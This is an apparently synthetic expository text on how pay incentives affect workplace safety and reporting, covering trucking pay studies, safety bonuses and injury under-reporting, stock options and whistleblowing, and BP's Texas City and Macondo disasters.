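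Few studies directly compare hourly pay with pay by the mile. Monaco and Williams (2000) used a survey of 537 drivers and found that those on hourly pay were about 10% less likely to have had a crash. Among drivers paid by the mile, those with higher rates were less likely to have had one. However, hourly drivers tend to have regular routes and sleep at home, which would probably make them safer under any pay scheme.

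A mileage rate can be a misleading measure of pay. Ryley and Belzer (2023), in *Compensation and crash incidence*, expected companies with higher mileage rates to have fewer crashes, as an earlier study of 1998 data had found. In data from 2018, however, companies with above-average rates had more crashes. They suspected that the cause was unpaid waiting, which they could not measure this time. For example, one company might pay 50 cents a mile plus $20 an hour for waiting, and another 60 cents a mile and nothing for waiting. A driver who covers 2,000 miles and waits 15 hours in a week earns $1,300 at the first company and $1,200 at the second. The second has the higher mileage rate, but its driver earns less and has a stronger incentive to rush. This explanation may be right, but Ryley and Belzer proposed it after seeing the result.

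### A 39% pay rise at one company

Most studies of pay level compare better-paid and worse-paid drivers at different companies, but J.B. Hunt, a very large American haulier, made a change that could be studied within one company. It used to hire beginners at low rates and train them on the job, and many soon left. On 25 February 1997 it raised wages by an average of 39.1% and began recruiting experienced drivers instead. The company still paid drivers by the mile, so the raise changed the level of pay but not the method.

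*Paying for Safety* (Belzer, Rodriguez and Sedo, 2002), a report for the US trucking regulator, compared crashes in the 13 months before the company announced the pay rise with those in the 13 months after it took effect. It counted every crash that did at least $200 of damage. The higher pay rate was associated with about 50% fewer crashes.

Crashes may have fallen because existing drivers became more careful or less tired, or because the company replaced risky drivers with safer ones. Drivers may also have gained experience, since beginners have the most crashes and the study spanned two and a half years. If recruitment explains the fall, another company can copy J.B. Hunt by hiring the industry's best drivers, but the whole industry cannot, because its worst drivers would still be working somewhere.

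In *Pay Incentives and Truck Driver Safety*, Rodríguez, Targa and Belzer (2006) tried to separate these explanations by controlling for drivers' earlier experience and what they had learned on the job. Crashes still fell among drivers who worked for the company both before and after the pay rise. Higher pay also made drivers less likely to leave, but this reduced crashes only by keeping older and more experienced drivers. Rodríguez and colleagues concluded that both drivers' characteristics and their incentives mattered.

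Higher pay seems to reduce crashes more through recruitment than through motivation. In one analysis of crash risk, at a mean rate of 34 cents a mile, drivers whose first recorded rate was 10% higher were 34% less likely to crash, while a later pay rise of 10% was associated with only a 6% lower risk. The difference linked to starting pay largely reflects whom a company can hire at each rate. The difference linked to later rises is closer to the effect of paying the same person more, though companies often give rises to drivers who have already proved safe.

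Faulkiner and Belzer (2019) later compared drivers hired under two pay regimes at a large American haulier. The experienced drivers hired at higher wages stayed longer and had lower crash costs. But as the lower-paid recruits gained experience, their probability of crashing moved closer to that of the higher-paid group. Experience therefore seems to explain much of the difference between the groups. Higher pay may still have contributed, because drivers who stay in the job have time to become experienced.

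The National Academies committee was not convinced that the pay rise made anyone drive more safely. It pointed out that the main analysis from 2002 lacked data on the experience of drivers already at the company, and that J.B. Hunt had said it would keep only the safest of them. A company that gets rid of drivers who crash will have a better record afterwards even if nobody drives differently. The 2006 analysis deals with part of this objection, but it cannot rule out the effects of other changes J.B. Hunt made at the same time, and it had no comparison company.

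The size of J.B. Hunt's 50% fall in crashes is also a reason for caution. In a federal study of serious lorry crashes, investigators found the car driver mainly responsible for 56% of those involving a car. Better pay for lorry drivers could do little to prevent most of these. J.B. Hunt's count also included crashes that were much less serious, which a careful lorry driver may find easier to avoid, so a 50% fall in the total need not mean a 50% fall in deaths.

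Studies of many companies also tend to find that better pay goes with fewer crashes. *Truck driver relative pay and motor carrier safety performance* found fewer crashes at companies in areas where drivers earn a lot compared with local households. A study of more than 40,000 companies, described in BGSU's *Higher truck driver pay is linked to safer roads* (2026), found that this link weakens when jobs are scarce or companies face rising costs. That fits the idea that well-paid drivers take care because they fear losing a good job. When jobs are scarce, even badly paid drivers fear losing theirs, so higher pay makes less difference. But both studies use average earnings in an area, so they can't show that the better-paid drivers in it are the ones who avoid crashes.

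### Nuclear plants with new owners

Stronger financial incentives do not always come with worse safety. From the late 1990s, many American nuclear reactors passed from utilities with state-regulated prices to independent companies that sold electricity on the market. The utilities could often recover their costs from customers. The new owners kept more of any saving and bore more of any loss, and some policymakers feared that they would neglect safety.

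Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared changes in safety at reactors that were sold with changes at reactors that were not. Safety did not worsen after the sales, and by some measures it improved.

One reason may be that a reactor must run reliably to make money. A 1,000-megawatt reactor that sells electricity at $40 per megawatt-hour loses $960,000 in revenue each day it is shut down. Many faults that threaten safety also shut the plant down, so an owner who wants more output has a reason to repair pumps and train staff. This is the favourable case in the multitask model, because output and safety support each other. The Santiago bus drivers were in the opposite situation, because overtaking earned them money at once and usually caused no accident.

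Owners also have more reason than most employees to consider the long term. An owner could lose decades of income if the regulator closes the plant, and will probably still own it when neglected maintenance causes trouble. A shift supervisor with a bonus for this year's output may have left by then. She loses the bonus if she stops the reactor to investigate an odd reading, but she loses almost nothing if the plant has to close in ten years. The sales changed the owners' incentives, and Hausman's result does not show what would happen if those owners passed the incentive on to control room staff as a bonus.

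Better management is another possible explanation. A company that buys several reactors can apply lessons from one to the others, which could have improved safety enough to hide some of the harm caused by the profit motive. Hausman also had to rely on fairly common events instead of severe accidents. An owner could become better at avoiding unplanned shutdowns while giving less attention to disasters that have never happened at its plants.

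### How far the data establish a cause

The National Academies committee concluded that the data were insufficient to determine whether pay methods affect safety in long-distance trucking. Almost every company in this part of the industry uses some form of piece rate, so there are few hourly drivers to compare with, and those few also differ in their routes, schedules and experience.

Companies that use the same pay method have very different safety records. The committee analysed 1,365 companies over 14 years and found that those with high crash rates tended to keep them. Large companies were safer on average, even though more of their drivers leave each year. Something other than the pay method must explain these differences, and management is a plausible explanation. Paying by the mile could still increase crashes. If it raised every company's crash rate by a fifth, the relative differences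 between companies would stay the same, and comparing them would not reveal the effect.

A company's violation record may not reliably indicate its crash risk. Companies that rely heavily on self-employed drivers, who have an especially strong incentive to cover more miles, commit more violations, but the committee did not find that they have more crashes.

A feasible and ethical trial that randomly assigns drivers to different pay methods seems possible, although the committee could not imagine one. Fehr and Goette randomised couriers' pay per trip. A haulier could start paying for waiting time at depots chosen by lot, which would be unlikely to endanger anyone. Several large fleets already monitor their drivers electronically, so the haulier could count warning signs such as hard braking and sudden swerves.

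So far, the evidence against pay per unit is strongest where workers can produce more by taking risks, as on Santiago's buses and in Sweden's forests. In Santiago, the incentive rewarded overtaking, drivers said they overtook, and their buses had more accidents. It is reasonable to believe that the piece rate caused some of these accidents, but the 67% figure also reflects any other differences between the two groups of companies. Higher pay is associated with fewer crashes in most of the trucking studies, and it probably helps companies recruit and keep safer drivers. It is much less certain that raising a driver's pay makes that driver more careful.

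## Bonuses, stock options and the reporting of problems

Accident figures like those from Santiago's buses and American trucking depend on somebody reporting the accidents. A worker who gets hurt, notices a hazard or discovers a fraud has to decide whether to tell anyone. If telling someone would cost her money, she may keep quiet, even if her pay doesn't affect how carefully she works.

### Bonuses for low injury figures

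*Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), distinguishes two ways of rewarding staff for safety. A rate-based scheme pays for a low number of reported injuries, for example $100 to each worker after a year with no reported injuries. A behaviour-based scheme pays for particular actions, such as pointing out a hazard. GAO estimated that in 2010, 22% of American manufacturers had rate-based schemes and 14% had behaviour-based ones.

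A rate-based scheme can lower the recorded injury rate without preventing any injuries. Suppose a crew of 20 averages one injury a quarter, and each member receives $500 for a quarter with none recorded. If injuries happen at random, a crew that reports every injury earns the bonus in about 37% of quarters (e<sup>−1</sup>). If members hide half their injuries, the recorded rate halves and they earn the bonus in about 61% of quarters (e<sup>−0.5</sup>).

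A crew member who reports a sprained wrist loses her $500 bonus for the quarter, and her colleagues lose $9,500 between them. Experts told GAO that this kind of peer pressure makes under-reporting more likely, as do large rewards and injuries that are minor or easy to hide. After one injury is reported, nobody else has a financial reason to hide theirs that quarter, because the bonus is already lost. A crew that hides injuries for the money should therefore have many quarters with no reported injuries and unusually few with exactly one.

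Staff can also change how an injury counts. American employers must record an injury that needs more than first aid, so a manager who has a cut taped instead of stitched may keep it out of the log. Canadian HR Reporter's *Reward behaviours, not outcomes* describes a group of construction companies that gives workers jackets and roadside emergency kits for avoiding lost-time accidents, those that keep someone off work. The group's safety manager, Brooks Patterson, doubts that anyone would hide an injury for a jacket, but he says the programme encourages injured staff to stay on in another role. That may be good for them, but it lowers the lost-time figure without making the original job safer.

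There is little direct evidence of under-reporting. GAO found six American studies of safety incentives in peer-reviewed journals from 2001 to 2011. Three found that injury rates fell, but recorded rates would also fall if workers hid injuries. Only two examined reporting, and neither found an effect. One covered only behaviour-based schemes, which give workers little reason to hide an injury. The other asked nurses in two states how often people reported injuries at their workplaces, so it relied on their memories and impressions. It is very weak evidence of how a large team bonus would affect reporting by a drilling crew.

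Researchers rarely have access to workers' medical records, so they cannot identify the injuries that staff kept from their employer. They can instead compare injuries that are easy to hide with injuries that are not. If a new bonus halved recorded sprains but not amputations, concealment would be a likelier explanation than better safety. GAO cites a study of a large retail chain where staff seemed to report fewer minor, easily hidden injuries when the company tested them for drugs after accidents. This suggests that workers conceal injuries when reporting them has personal consequences, although the consequence in that case was a drug test and not a lost bonus.

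Bonuses cannot be the only reason for under-reporting. E&MJ's *Why miners report or do not report safety relevant information* cites research suggesting that American regulators' databases miss about 60% of injuries. Only a minority of manufacturers have rate-based schemes, which could not easily account for such a large share.

Companies have their own reasons to want low injury rates, as some customers ask a manufacturer for its rate before they sign a contract. GAO estimated that 38% of the contractors who received such requests had rate-based schemes, compared with 13% of those who did not. Patterson said that a single lost-time accident could lose his company its next contract. A worker who doesn't report an injury may therefore be doing what her employer wants, even if she receives no bonus.

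The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) uses injury records to decide which workplaces to inspect, so hiding injuries can also keep inspectors away. In March 2012 the agency warned that rewards for injury-free periods might break its rules on retaliation and record-keeping, according to Bracewell's *Employer Safety Incentive Programs Might be Unlawful*. Insurance Journal's *Do Safety Incentives Discourage Reporting of Job Injuries* (2012) reported that OSHA preferred incentives such as T-shirts for safety committee members and modest rewards for safety suggestions. A rule that took effect at the end of 2016 prohibited employers from discouraging injury reports, according to SHRM's *Tying Safety Performance to Incentive Pay Can Backfire*. In an October 2018 memorandum, OSHA explained that this rule did not ban all schemes that reward low injury rates. Employers could offset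 the pressure not to report, for example by also rewarding workers who identified hazards.

### The 26 companies that described harm

*Rewarding safety performance* (Chadwick-Jones, 2022) reports on interviews with senior leaders from 27 companies in dangerous industries such as oil and gas, aviation and nuclear power. Leaders from 26 of the companies described negative effects of safety bonuses, particularly under-reporting. About 85% of the oil and gas companies linked bonuses to safety results, compared with about 20% of those in aviation and nuclear power.

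The figure of 26 comes from preliminary interviews that Chadwick-Jones and her colleagues used to prepare a study of one multinational energy company, published in *Safety Science*. It counts companies whose leaders described a problem. Nobody measured how many reports were missing, so a company whose leader knew of one hidden injury counts as much as one whose leader knew of a hundred.

For the main study, the team interviewed 48 employees from every level of the energy company. Part of their annual bonus depended on the number of recordable injuries, and another part on releases of hazardous material. Many thought this could lead staff to leave incidents unreported or classify them as less serious. Yet nearly all thought the bonus had no tangible effect on safety itself. They could not see how their own work affected company-wide figures, and they said they wanted to keep people safe anyway.

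Both opinions could be right, because a bonus too small to change how people work may still change what they report. One worker has very little effect on a multinational's injury rate, but a manager classifying yesterday's accident can lower the count by one immediately and with certainty.

Many interviewees nevertheless wanted safety to remain part of the bonus, because it showed that the company valued safety as well as profit. *Do incentives work* (2014), a study of managers' motivations, likewise concludes that companies that use incentives for financial performance must also use them for safety, especially to prevent major accidents. The energy company dropped the injury measure but kept the one for hazardous releases while it phased out the policy. Staff may find a large release harder to hide than a sprained wrist, but they could still leave a small leak unreported.

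BP, where Chadwick-Jones used to be a safety leader, has also moved away from bonuses based on injuries, according to Safety Labs' *The Dangers of Safety Incentives with Diane Chadwick-Jones*. By contrast, in late 2010, after the Gulf of Mexico spill, it had based the entire bonus for one quarter on safety, compliance and risk management, which had previously counted for much less than financial and operational targets. Lou Vujanich, a pay consultant quoted by Canadian HR Reporter, warned that staff would stop paying attention to safety targets they thought they could not meet.

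### Stock options and silence about fraud

Equity gives staff a more general reason to keep quiet, because bad news tends to lower the share price. This matters especially for stock options, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price. Suppose an accountant has options to buy 1,000 shares at $20 each, and her company's false accounts have raised the market price to $30. She could make $10,000 by using the options and selling the shares. If she exposes the fraud and the price drops by 20% to $24, she could make only $4,000. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) found that share prices fell by an average of 20% in the two days around the exposure of an alleged fraud at a large American company.

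Call, Kedia and Rajgopal (2016), in *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, studied whether companies that misreport their finances give more stock options to ordinary employees, and whether those options are associated with less whistleblowing. They examined 784 shareholder lawsuits against 663 companies from 1996 to 2011. They compared these companies with others in a database of executive pay that had faced no such allegation, according to Athens CEO's *New Research from Columbia Business School Explains Why There Are So Few Whistle-blowers* (2016). Their main measure was the number of shares covered by new options for ordinary staff, as a percentage of all the company's shares. Posner (2016) lists the averages on a law firm's blog.

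| Companies and period | Options granted to ordinary staff, as a share of all company shares |
|---|---|
| No alleged misreporting | 1.62% |
| Alleged misreporting: before it began | 2.17% |
| Alleged misreporting: while it continued | 2.49% |
| Alleged misreporting: after it became public | 1.67% |
| While it continued, with an employee whistleblower | 1.37% |
| While it continued, with no employee whistleblower | 2.44% |

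Among companies that misreported, those without a whistleblower granted 78% more stock options than those with one. Call and colleagues think managers may have used the options to discourage employees from speaking up.

That is possible, but there are other explanations. The misreporting companies already granted more options than the comparison group before the alleged violations began, so they may just have tended to pay staff this way. Misreporting also inflates the share price, which makes options more attractive to employees and a convenient substitute for cash. The drop in grants afterwards could mean that managers no longer needed to buy silence, or that employees no longer wanted options in a company whose reputation had collapsed.

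The comparison between companies with and without whistleblowers has similar problems. Both the use of stock options and the chance of a large reward for whistleblowing vary by industry. Unhappy staff may be more willing to report their employer and less interested in its shares. Granting options across the workforce would also be an expensive way to bribe staff to stay silent. If only ten accountants know about a fraud, managers could pay those ten for far less, though large payments to them might look suspicious.

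Sloan (2016), in *Discussion of: Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, called the evidence largely circumstantial and puzzling in several respects. Call and colleagues also called it "circumstantial", because they could not observe why employees did or did not speak up. The results are consistent with options discouraging whistleblowing, but they are weak evidence of the size of the effect.

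Options may affect ordinary business decisions too. Holderness, Huffman and Lewis-Western (2019), in *Rank and File Equity Compensation and Earnings Management*, found that when ordinary employees received more pay in options, their companies managed reported earnings more, mainly through real activities such as cutting or postponing spending rather than through accounting entries. The link was weaker where monitoring was more intense, and neither a shortage of cash nor an overvalued share price explained it. These spending decisions are more relevant to safety than accounting fraud is, because a company can also raise this year's profit by postponing maintenance. But the study was about earnings and does not show that employees neglected safety work.

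The terms of the equity may matter as much as the amount. Scheetz, Wall and Wilson, in *How stock options influence whistleblowing intentions*, gave 211 participants hypothetical options that would vest either soon or much later. The market price was either above the option price, which made the options valuable, or below it. Participants close to vesting were more willing to report fraud if their options were valuable, while those far from vesting were most willing if their options were worth nothing.

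This contradicts the idea that people with more to lose always keep quiet. Scheetz and colleagues suggest that some participants wanted to stop the fraud before it did more damage to the company. The results may also reflect self-interest. Half of the option holders said they would sell their shares if they discovered a fraud and had the chance, and someone who plans to sell before reporting loses little by reporting. An earlier experiment by Rose, Brink and Norman found that people with shares they could sell freely were less willing to report than people with restricted shares. All these participants were saying what they would do at imaginary companies, so their savings and jobs were not at risk.

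### Paying people to report

Money can also encourage people to speak up. Under the US False Claims Act, someone who reports fraud against the government can receive 15% to 30% of the money it recovers. This matters most in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills. Among 216 alleged frauds at large companies between 1996 and 2004, Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41% of healthcare cases, but only 14% of those in other industries. The difference remained after they adjusted for other features of the industries.

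The successful whistleblowers in Dyck and colleagues' sample who used the Act received an average of $46.7 million. But 82% of the employees who gave their names said they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or had their duties significantly changed. That figure comes from only 17 people, and the sample could not include frauds that nobody exposed. Dyck and colleagues found no evidence that legal protections introduced in 2002 had made employees more likely to come forward.

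In a later study, *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs*, Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021) examined more than 5,000 lawsuits under the Act from 1994 to 2012. During that period, three appeals-court decisions made whistleblowing more lucrative in some parts of the country but not others. Courts in the affected areas received 6.9% more lawsuits than they otherwise would have. The government investigated the average case for 36.5% longer, and the shares of cases that it joined and that ended in a settlement each rose by about 3%. These results suggest that the money did not mainly attract baseless claims, which the government would probably have dismissed quickly. Employees also did not become less likely to raise the problem inside the company first.

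Dey and colleagues also compared whistleblowers with coworkers of the same sex, of similar age and in similar jobs. Whistleblowers earned about $6,500 a year less in the long term. Their expected award was about $140,000, which would replace 21 years of that loss, ignoring interest. But that award is an average that someone whose case fails would not receive, and most employees cannot tell in advance how a court will treat their evidence.

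In theory, a reward could also crowd out people's other reasons for speaking up. *Motivating Whistleblowers* (Butler, Serra and Spagnolo, 2017) tested this in a laboratory. Rewards made participants significantly more likely to report wrongdoing and did not substantially weaken the motivating effect of other people's expected approval or disapproval.

### From accounting fraud to safety warnings

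A person who reports accounting fraud can often point to a false invoice or a hidden debt, though the facts may still be unclear. The cases that Dyck and colleagues studied ended in settlements, so they could not always tell fraud from negligence or honest mistakes. Safety warnings are usually harder to verify, because a plant can run for years without anyone learning whether a supervisor was right that a valve was unsafe.

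Staff may keep quiet about problems for different reasons. An accountant who says nothing about a false invoice probably knows that something is wrong. But self-serving bias may lead a supervisor with valuable stock options to believe that a faulty valve is safe. She then sees nothing to report, so neither a reward nor legal protection would make her speak up.

Owning shares may encourage employees to give some warnings. Exposing a fraud usually lowers the share price, but a private warning about a cracked pipe can protect it by preventing an explosion. An employee with shares has a financial reason to tell her manager about the pipe if the repair is cheap compared with the accident. But if the repair would close the plant for months, or if her manager ignores her and she considers going public, speaking up could lower the value of her shares, as it could for the accountant. The findings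 on stock options are therefore more relevant to public warnings and costly stoppages than to routine reports of hazards.

Rewards for safety warnings are difficult to design. Under the False Claims Act, whistleblowers receive a share of the money the government recovers, but when a company acts on a warning and prevents an accident, there is nothing to recover. A reward that depended on later harm would pay only people whose warnings managers had ignored. Employers could instead pay for every warning, but they would receive more false alarms. Suppose staff notice 1,000 odd readings a year, of which 10 are dangerous. Without a reward, they report 8 of the dangerous readings and 42 harmless ones. If the employer pays $100 per report, they report all 10 and 190 harmless ones. The employer learns of two more dangers, but the share of reports that identify a danger falls from 16% to 5%.

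The two extra reports help only if someone still investigates properly. In the experiment in *Whistle-Blower Protection* (Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider, 2017), easily available protection led to more truthful reports but also more false ones, and the false ones weakened prosecutors' incentive to investigate. A mistaken safety warning is usually less harmful than a false accusation of fraud, because checking a valve does not put anyone's reputation at risk. An employer can therefore tolerate many more false alarms about valves if each check is cheap, but far fewer if every warning stops production for a week.

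## Accident inquiries and interviews in hazardous industries

Companies rarely publish staff appraisals or the formulas for supervisors' bonuses, but after a major accident, investigators can often obtain these documents and question the people who made the decisions. Two disasters involving the oil company BP produced unusually full records of this kind.

### The refinery bonus at Texas City

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) describes how workers at BP's Texas City refinery overfilled a tower with flammable liquid while restarting a processing unit on 23 March 2005. The liquid overflowed into a drum and shot out of its open stack. The resulting explosion and fire killed 15 people and injured 180. Everyone who died was in or near temporary trailers, some as close as 121 feet from the drum.

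For several years before the explosion, the refinery had a bonus scheme called the Variable Pay Plan, which based 50% of the bonus on "cost leadership" and 10% on safety. In 2003 and 2004 the only safety measure was the recordable injury rate, the annual number of injuries and illnesses per 100 full-time workers, which did not include deaths. Managers also had individual performance contracts that affected their pay. These gave the most weight to financial results and cost reduction, and usually less than 20% to health, safety and environmental measures combined.

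Suppose a manager under such a plan can earn a bonus of $10,000, of which $5,000 depends on cost and $1,000 on injuries. If she postpones testing the relief valves for a year, the refinery saves money and the injury rate almost certainly stays the same, so her bonus would probably rise. Giving safety more weight would not have solved this, even if injuries had counted for half the bonus, because the delay would still be unlikely to change the injury rate that year.

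Injury rates mainly reflect slips, falls and cut hands, because these are common. A refinery with 2,000 workers and a rate of 1 per 100 has 20 recordable injuries a year. If the annual chance of an explosion that injures 180 people doubles from 1 in 500 to 1 in 250, the expected number of injuries rises by only 0.36 a year, and in most years the actual number does not change. A campaign to make people wear gloves could therefore raise a bonus based on the injury rate far more than preventing that increase in explosion risk would.

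Process safety is the prevention of fires, explosions and toxic releases, as distinct from the personal safety of individual workers. The refinery's process safety group tracked measures such as equipment inspections and relief valve tests, but managers left them out of the bonus plan and the performance contracts. Similarly, the refinery's behavioural programme produced 48,000 observations of people at work in 2004, but these did not typically cover safety systems or management decisions.

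A 2002 study of the refinery, which BP shared with executives in London, reported more than 80 releases of flammable hydrocarbons in two years and serious concern about a major accident. Three people died there in 2004. Yet BP's chief executive praised that year as the refinery's best ever for safety because of its low injury rate, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016).

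BP also set up an independent panel under James Baker, a former US secretary of state. The panel concluded that BP had mistaken improving injury rates for a sign of acceptable process safety, as Izundu reported in the Oil & Gas Journal. In its opening statement, the panel warned that a long period without an accident can make people complacent (BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel, 2007).

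It is harder to tell whether the bonus contributed to the explosion. The Chemical Safety Board said that cost-cutting in the 1990s, first by the previous owner, Amoco, and then by BP, had left the refinery vulnerable. The Baker panel found no evidence that BP had intentionally scrimped on safety to cut costs, according to CNNMoney's *Safety panel slams BP over refinery blast* (2007). BP pointed out that its own inquiry had not identified budget decisions as a root cause, as EHS Today's *CSB* noted. The board and the panel disagree less than they seem to, because a budget cut can weaken safety unintentionally.

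The board listed the bonus plan as one of several signs of BP's lack of attention to major accidents. The same priorities may have produced both the budget cuts and the bonus formula, in which case improving the formula alone might have achieved little.

The drum is a good example. Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP* reports that a flare system, which burns off escaping gas, would have prevented the accident or made it much less severe, but cost discouraged managers from installing one. That decision fits an incentive to save money. But attempts to remove drums of this type go back to 1991, when Amoco owned the refinery, so BP's bonus cannot explain why the drum was still there when BP took over in 1999.

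The most direct criticism of performance pay concerned accidents in 2000 at BP's Grangemouth complex in Scotland. A 2004 account of the lessons, quoted by the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, blamed too much focus on short-term cost reduction, reinforced by targets in performance contracts, and said that staff eventually stopped asking the right questions. This is a judgement rather than a measurement, but it appeared a year before the Texas City explosion. At the time of the explosion, BP's performance contracts still contained no process safety measures.

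### Pay and appraisal on the Macondo well

On 20 April 2010, oil and gas surged up BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico and exploded on the Deepwater Horizon, a rig BP was leasing from Transocean, killing eleven people. Holmstrom later used the accident to illustrate his model of workers with several tasks. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill's *Chief Counsel's Report* (2011) supplies many of the details.

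BP's more senior drilling staff earned salaries of over $200,000 and annual bonuses of over $100,000. The bonuses depended partly on appraisals, which emphasised how many days a team took to drill each 10,000 feet and how much a well cost compared with its approved budget. John Guide led the wells team, and in 2009 his supervisor noted that he had championed a culture in which "every dollar counts". Early in 2010 another manager listed finishing wells within their target times as the top priority for himself and Guide.

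Staff on the rig compared the time each task took with the fastest on record. BP also tracked the cost of about 10,000 items, from a $15 cargo box to the rig itself at about $533,000 a day. By the time of the blowout, BP had spent more than $142 million on a well it had expected to cost $96 million, and the work was at least 38 days late.

Safety came first on the appraisal forms, but it was measured mostly by recordable injuries and safety meetings. Another official investigation found that BP had no measure for occupational safety comparable to its cost target, according to EHS Today's *Deepwater production rewarded safety ignored*. The forms that the commission's counsel described contradict that finding, but they support the wider criticism because an injury count is a poor measure of blowout risk.

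On 8 March, six weeks before the disaster, oil or gas entered the well, which drillers call a kick, and the crew responded slowly. BP's rules required staff to record the kick in its incident database, but nobody did, and Guide later said he had not known about the requirement. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board suggests the speed of a crew's response to kicks as a useful safety measure. Neither BP's performance contracts nor Transocean's bonus formula included any such measure. When the well blew out, executives were visiting the rig, partly to celebrate its low injury rate.

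Transocean's 2009 bonus formula for senior managers weighted financial results at 70% and safety at 20%. For 2010, despite the 11 deaths, the safety part of the formula produced a payout of 115%, which a board committee then reduced to 67.4%. Transocean's injury rate that year was 0.74 per 100 full-time workers. In a company with 20,000 workers, that rate would mean about 148 cases a year, so 11 more would raise it only slightly.

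In the last stage, the team had to seal the well with cement and leave it safe for later use. The National Commission's counsel listed nine decisions that increased risk even though a safer alternative was available. In the table, the riser is the pipe that connects the rig to the seabed, and centralizers hold the well's steel lining in the middle of the hole so that cement can surround it evenly.

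| Decision | Mainly made by | Saved time? |
|---|---|---|
| Not waiting for more centralizers of the preferred design | BP onshore | Yes |
| Not waiting for tests of the cement's stability, or redesigning it | Halliburton (the cement contractor) onshore | Yes |
| Not surveying the finished cement with instruments | BP onshore | Yes |
| Pumping leftover materials into the well to avoid having to dispose of them | BP onshore | Yes |
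| Removing heavy drilling mud from the riser before setting an upper cement plug | BP onshore | Unclear |
| Setting that plug 3,000 feet below the seabed, in seawater | BP onshore | Unclear |
| Not installing extra physical barriers | BP onshore | Yes |
| Not investigating worrying results from a pressure test | BP on the rig | Yes |
| Doing other jobs while replacing mud with seawater | Transocean on the rig | Yes |

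Guide argued in an email that additional centralizers might get stuck and would take ten hours to install. At the rig's daily rate, those hours would have cost about $220,000. Guide later told investigators that he had suggested waiting at one point, but that waiting longer would also have been risky. Nobody knows whether more centralizers would have prevented the disaster, because investigators could not establish exactly why the cement failed.

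Overlapping safeguards are tempting to cut, because each one seems unnecessary as long as the others work. At Macondo, the team skipped a survey of the cement, which they may have thought wasteful when a pressure test was due soon afterwards. If each check independently misses a bad cement job one time in ten, both will miss it one time in a hundred. Dropping the survey therefore makes an undetected failure ten times as likely, but staff will usually see no difference. The Macondo team then misread the pressure test. *Macondo Well Deepwater Horizon Blowout* (National Academies, 2012) found that they replaced the mud with seawater although repeated tests had failed to show that the cement was sound.

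### Whether pay changed the decisions

Fred Bartlit, the spill commission's chief counsel, said in November 2010 that his team had found no case of "a conscious decision to favor dollars over safety". Consumer Watchdog's *BP Cost-Cutting Was a Culture, Not a Set of Rules* called this statement barely relevant, because a culture of saving money does not depend on such decisions. According to SEJ's *Chart Pulled from Spill Commission Counsel's Report Belies Conclusions*, commission staff had prepared a chart of 11 risky decisions for that month's presentation but withdrew it at the last minute.

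A committee of the US House of Representatives had already concluded that BP repeatedly chose risky procedures to save time and money. Facing South's *Spill panel* (2010) reports that the committee's evidence included internal emails stating that the chosen well design would save at least three days. The alternative would have cost $7 million to $10 million more. But the commission's deputy chief counsel said the chosen design was not a problem in itself, so the cheaper option was not necessarily more dangerous.

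According to The Independent, the commission's final report stated that, "whether purposeful or not", many of the decisions that increased the risk clearly saved time and money. The National Commission's chief counsel wrote in his own report that it was reasonable to infer that the delays and extra costs had influenced decisions, consciously or unconsciously. That inference concerns the pressure created by a late and expensive well, and bonuses are only one possible source of such pressure.

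Almost all the staff denied that this pressure had affected them. Their denials are weak evidence, because people who might be blamed for 11 deaths have a strong reason to deny being influenced, and people with a self-serving bias would believe their own denials.

These inquiries establish that BP rewarded speed and economy and that most of the listed decisions were consistent with those rewards, but they cannot show that staff on a flat salary would have decided differently. Almost any extra precaution on a rig takes time, which is expensive, so omitting one saves money whatever the motive. Staff who were overconfident, tired or badly trained could have made much the same choices.

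The counsel's table also leaves out decisions that delayed the work. For example, BP staff kept the hole open for several days to take measurements, which added some risk and delayed the well further. Investigators would need to count such decisions as well as those that saved time to find out how strongly staff favoured speed.

By April, the financial stake in some of these decisions may have been small. Macondo was already in the slowest tenth of comparable wells, and would have had to be more than ten days faster per 10,000 feet to leave that group. Spending ten more hours on the centralizers could not have changed that. Guide's bonus may have depended on smaller differences in time and cost, but he and his colleagues could also have learned from years of appraisals to save hours out of habit, even when doing so earned them nothing.

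Staff at three companies made decisions that saved time, although the companies had different incentives. Transocean received a daily rate for the rig, so it would have earned more from a longer job, but it also had reason to please BP. Professional pride may have mattered too. Steve Lewis, a drilling expert, told the commission that drillers compete to be the fastest and that managers have to counter this deliberately.

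The people on the rig were also risking their own lives. The supervisors who misread the pressure test are much more likely to have made a sincere mistake than to have knowingly accepted a serious chance of an explosion for a bonus, though they could still have made that mistake because they wanted to finish. People onshore, who were in no physical danger, made seven of the nine decisions.

Hindsight makes motives even harder to judge. Investigators know which pressure reading mattered, but the crew had a puzzling result and an explanation from experienced colleagues. That explanation was implausible, but its flaws are easier to see after a blowout. Readers who think the warning was obvious will look for a special reason the crew ignored it, and can easily settle on a large bonus.

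The other problem is that inquiries seldom examine companies that had the same incentives but no disaster. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board lists several plants that had good injury records before a serious accident, including a Phillips chemical plant in Texas where explosions killed 23 people in 1989, and a Tesoro refinery in Washington state where seven died in 2010, weeks after it won a national safety award. These cases prove that a low injury rate does not guarantee process safety, but not that the rate is useless as an indicator of it. If nine refineries in ten have good injury records, about nine explosions in ten will happen at refineries with good records even if injury records and explosions are unrelated.

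The incentives at Macondo were not unusual either. Days per 10,000 feet is a common industry measure of drilling speed, and an audit of North Sea drilling in 2012 and 2013 found that penalties for slow progress were common there. The auditors worried that nobody was considering how these penalties might affect a driller's safety decisions. But most wells drilled under such terms do not blow out, so the Macondo blowout alone cannot show how much the terms increase the risk.

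One disaster can be weak evidence that bonuses made a company's sites more dangerous. Suppose a company pays bonuses for cost-cutting at five refineries for six years, and that the bonuses, if harmful, double each refinery's annual chance of a deadly explosion from 1 in 500 to 1 in 250. The chance of at least one explosion in that time is about 11% if the bonuses are harmful and about 6% if they are harmless. Someone who initially thought the two possibilities equally likely should, after an explosion, put the chance that the bonuses are harmful at about two-thirds.

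### What managers said about their bonuses

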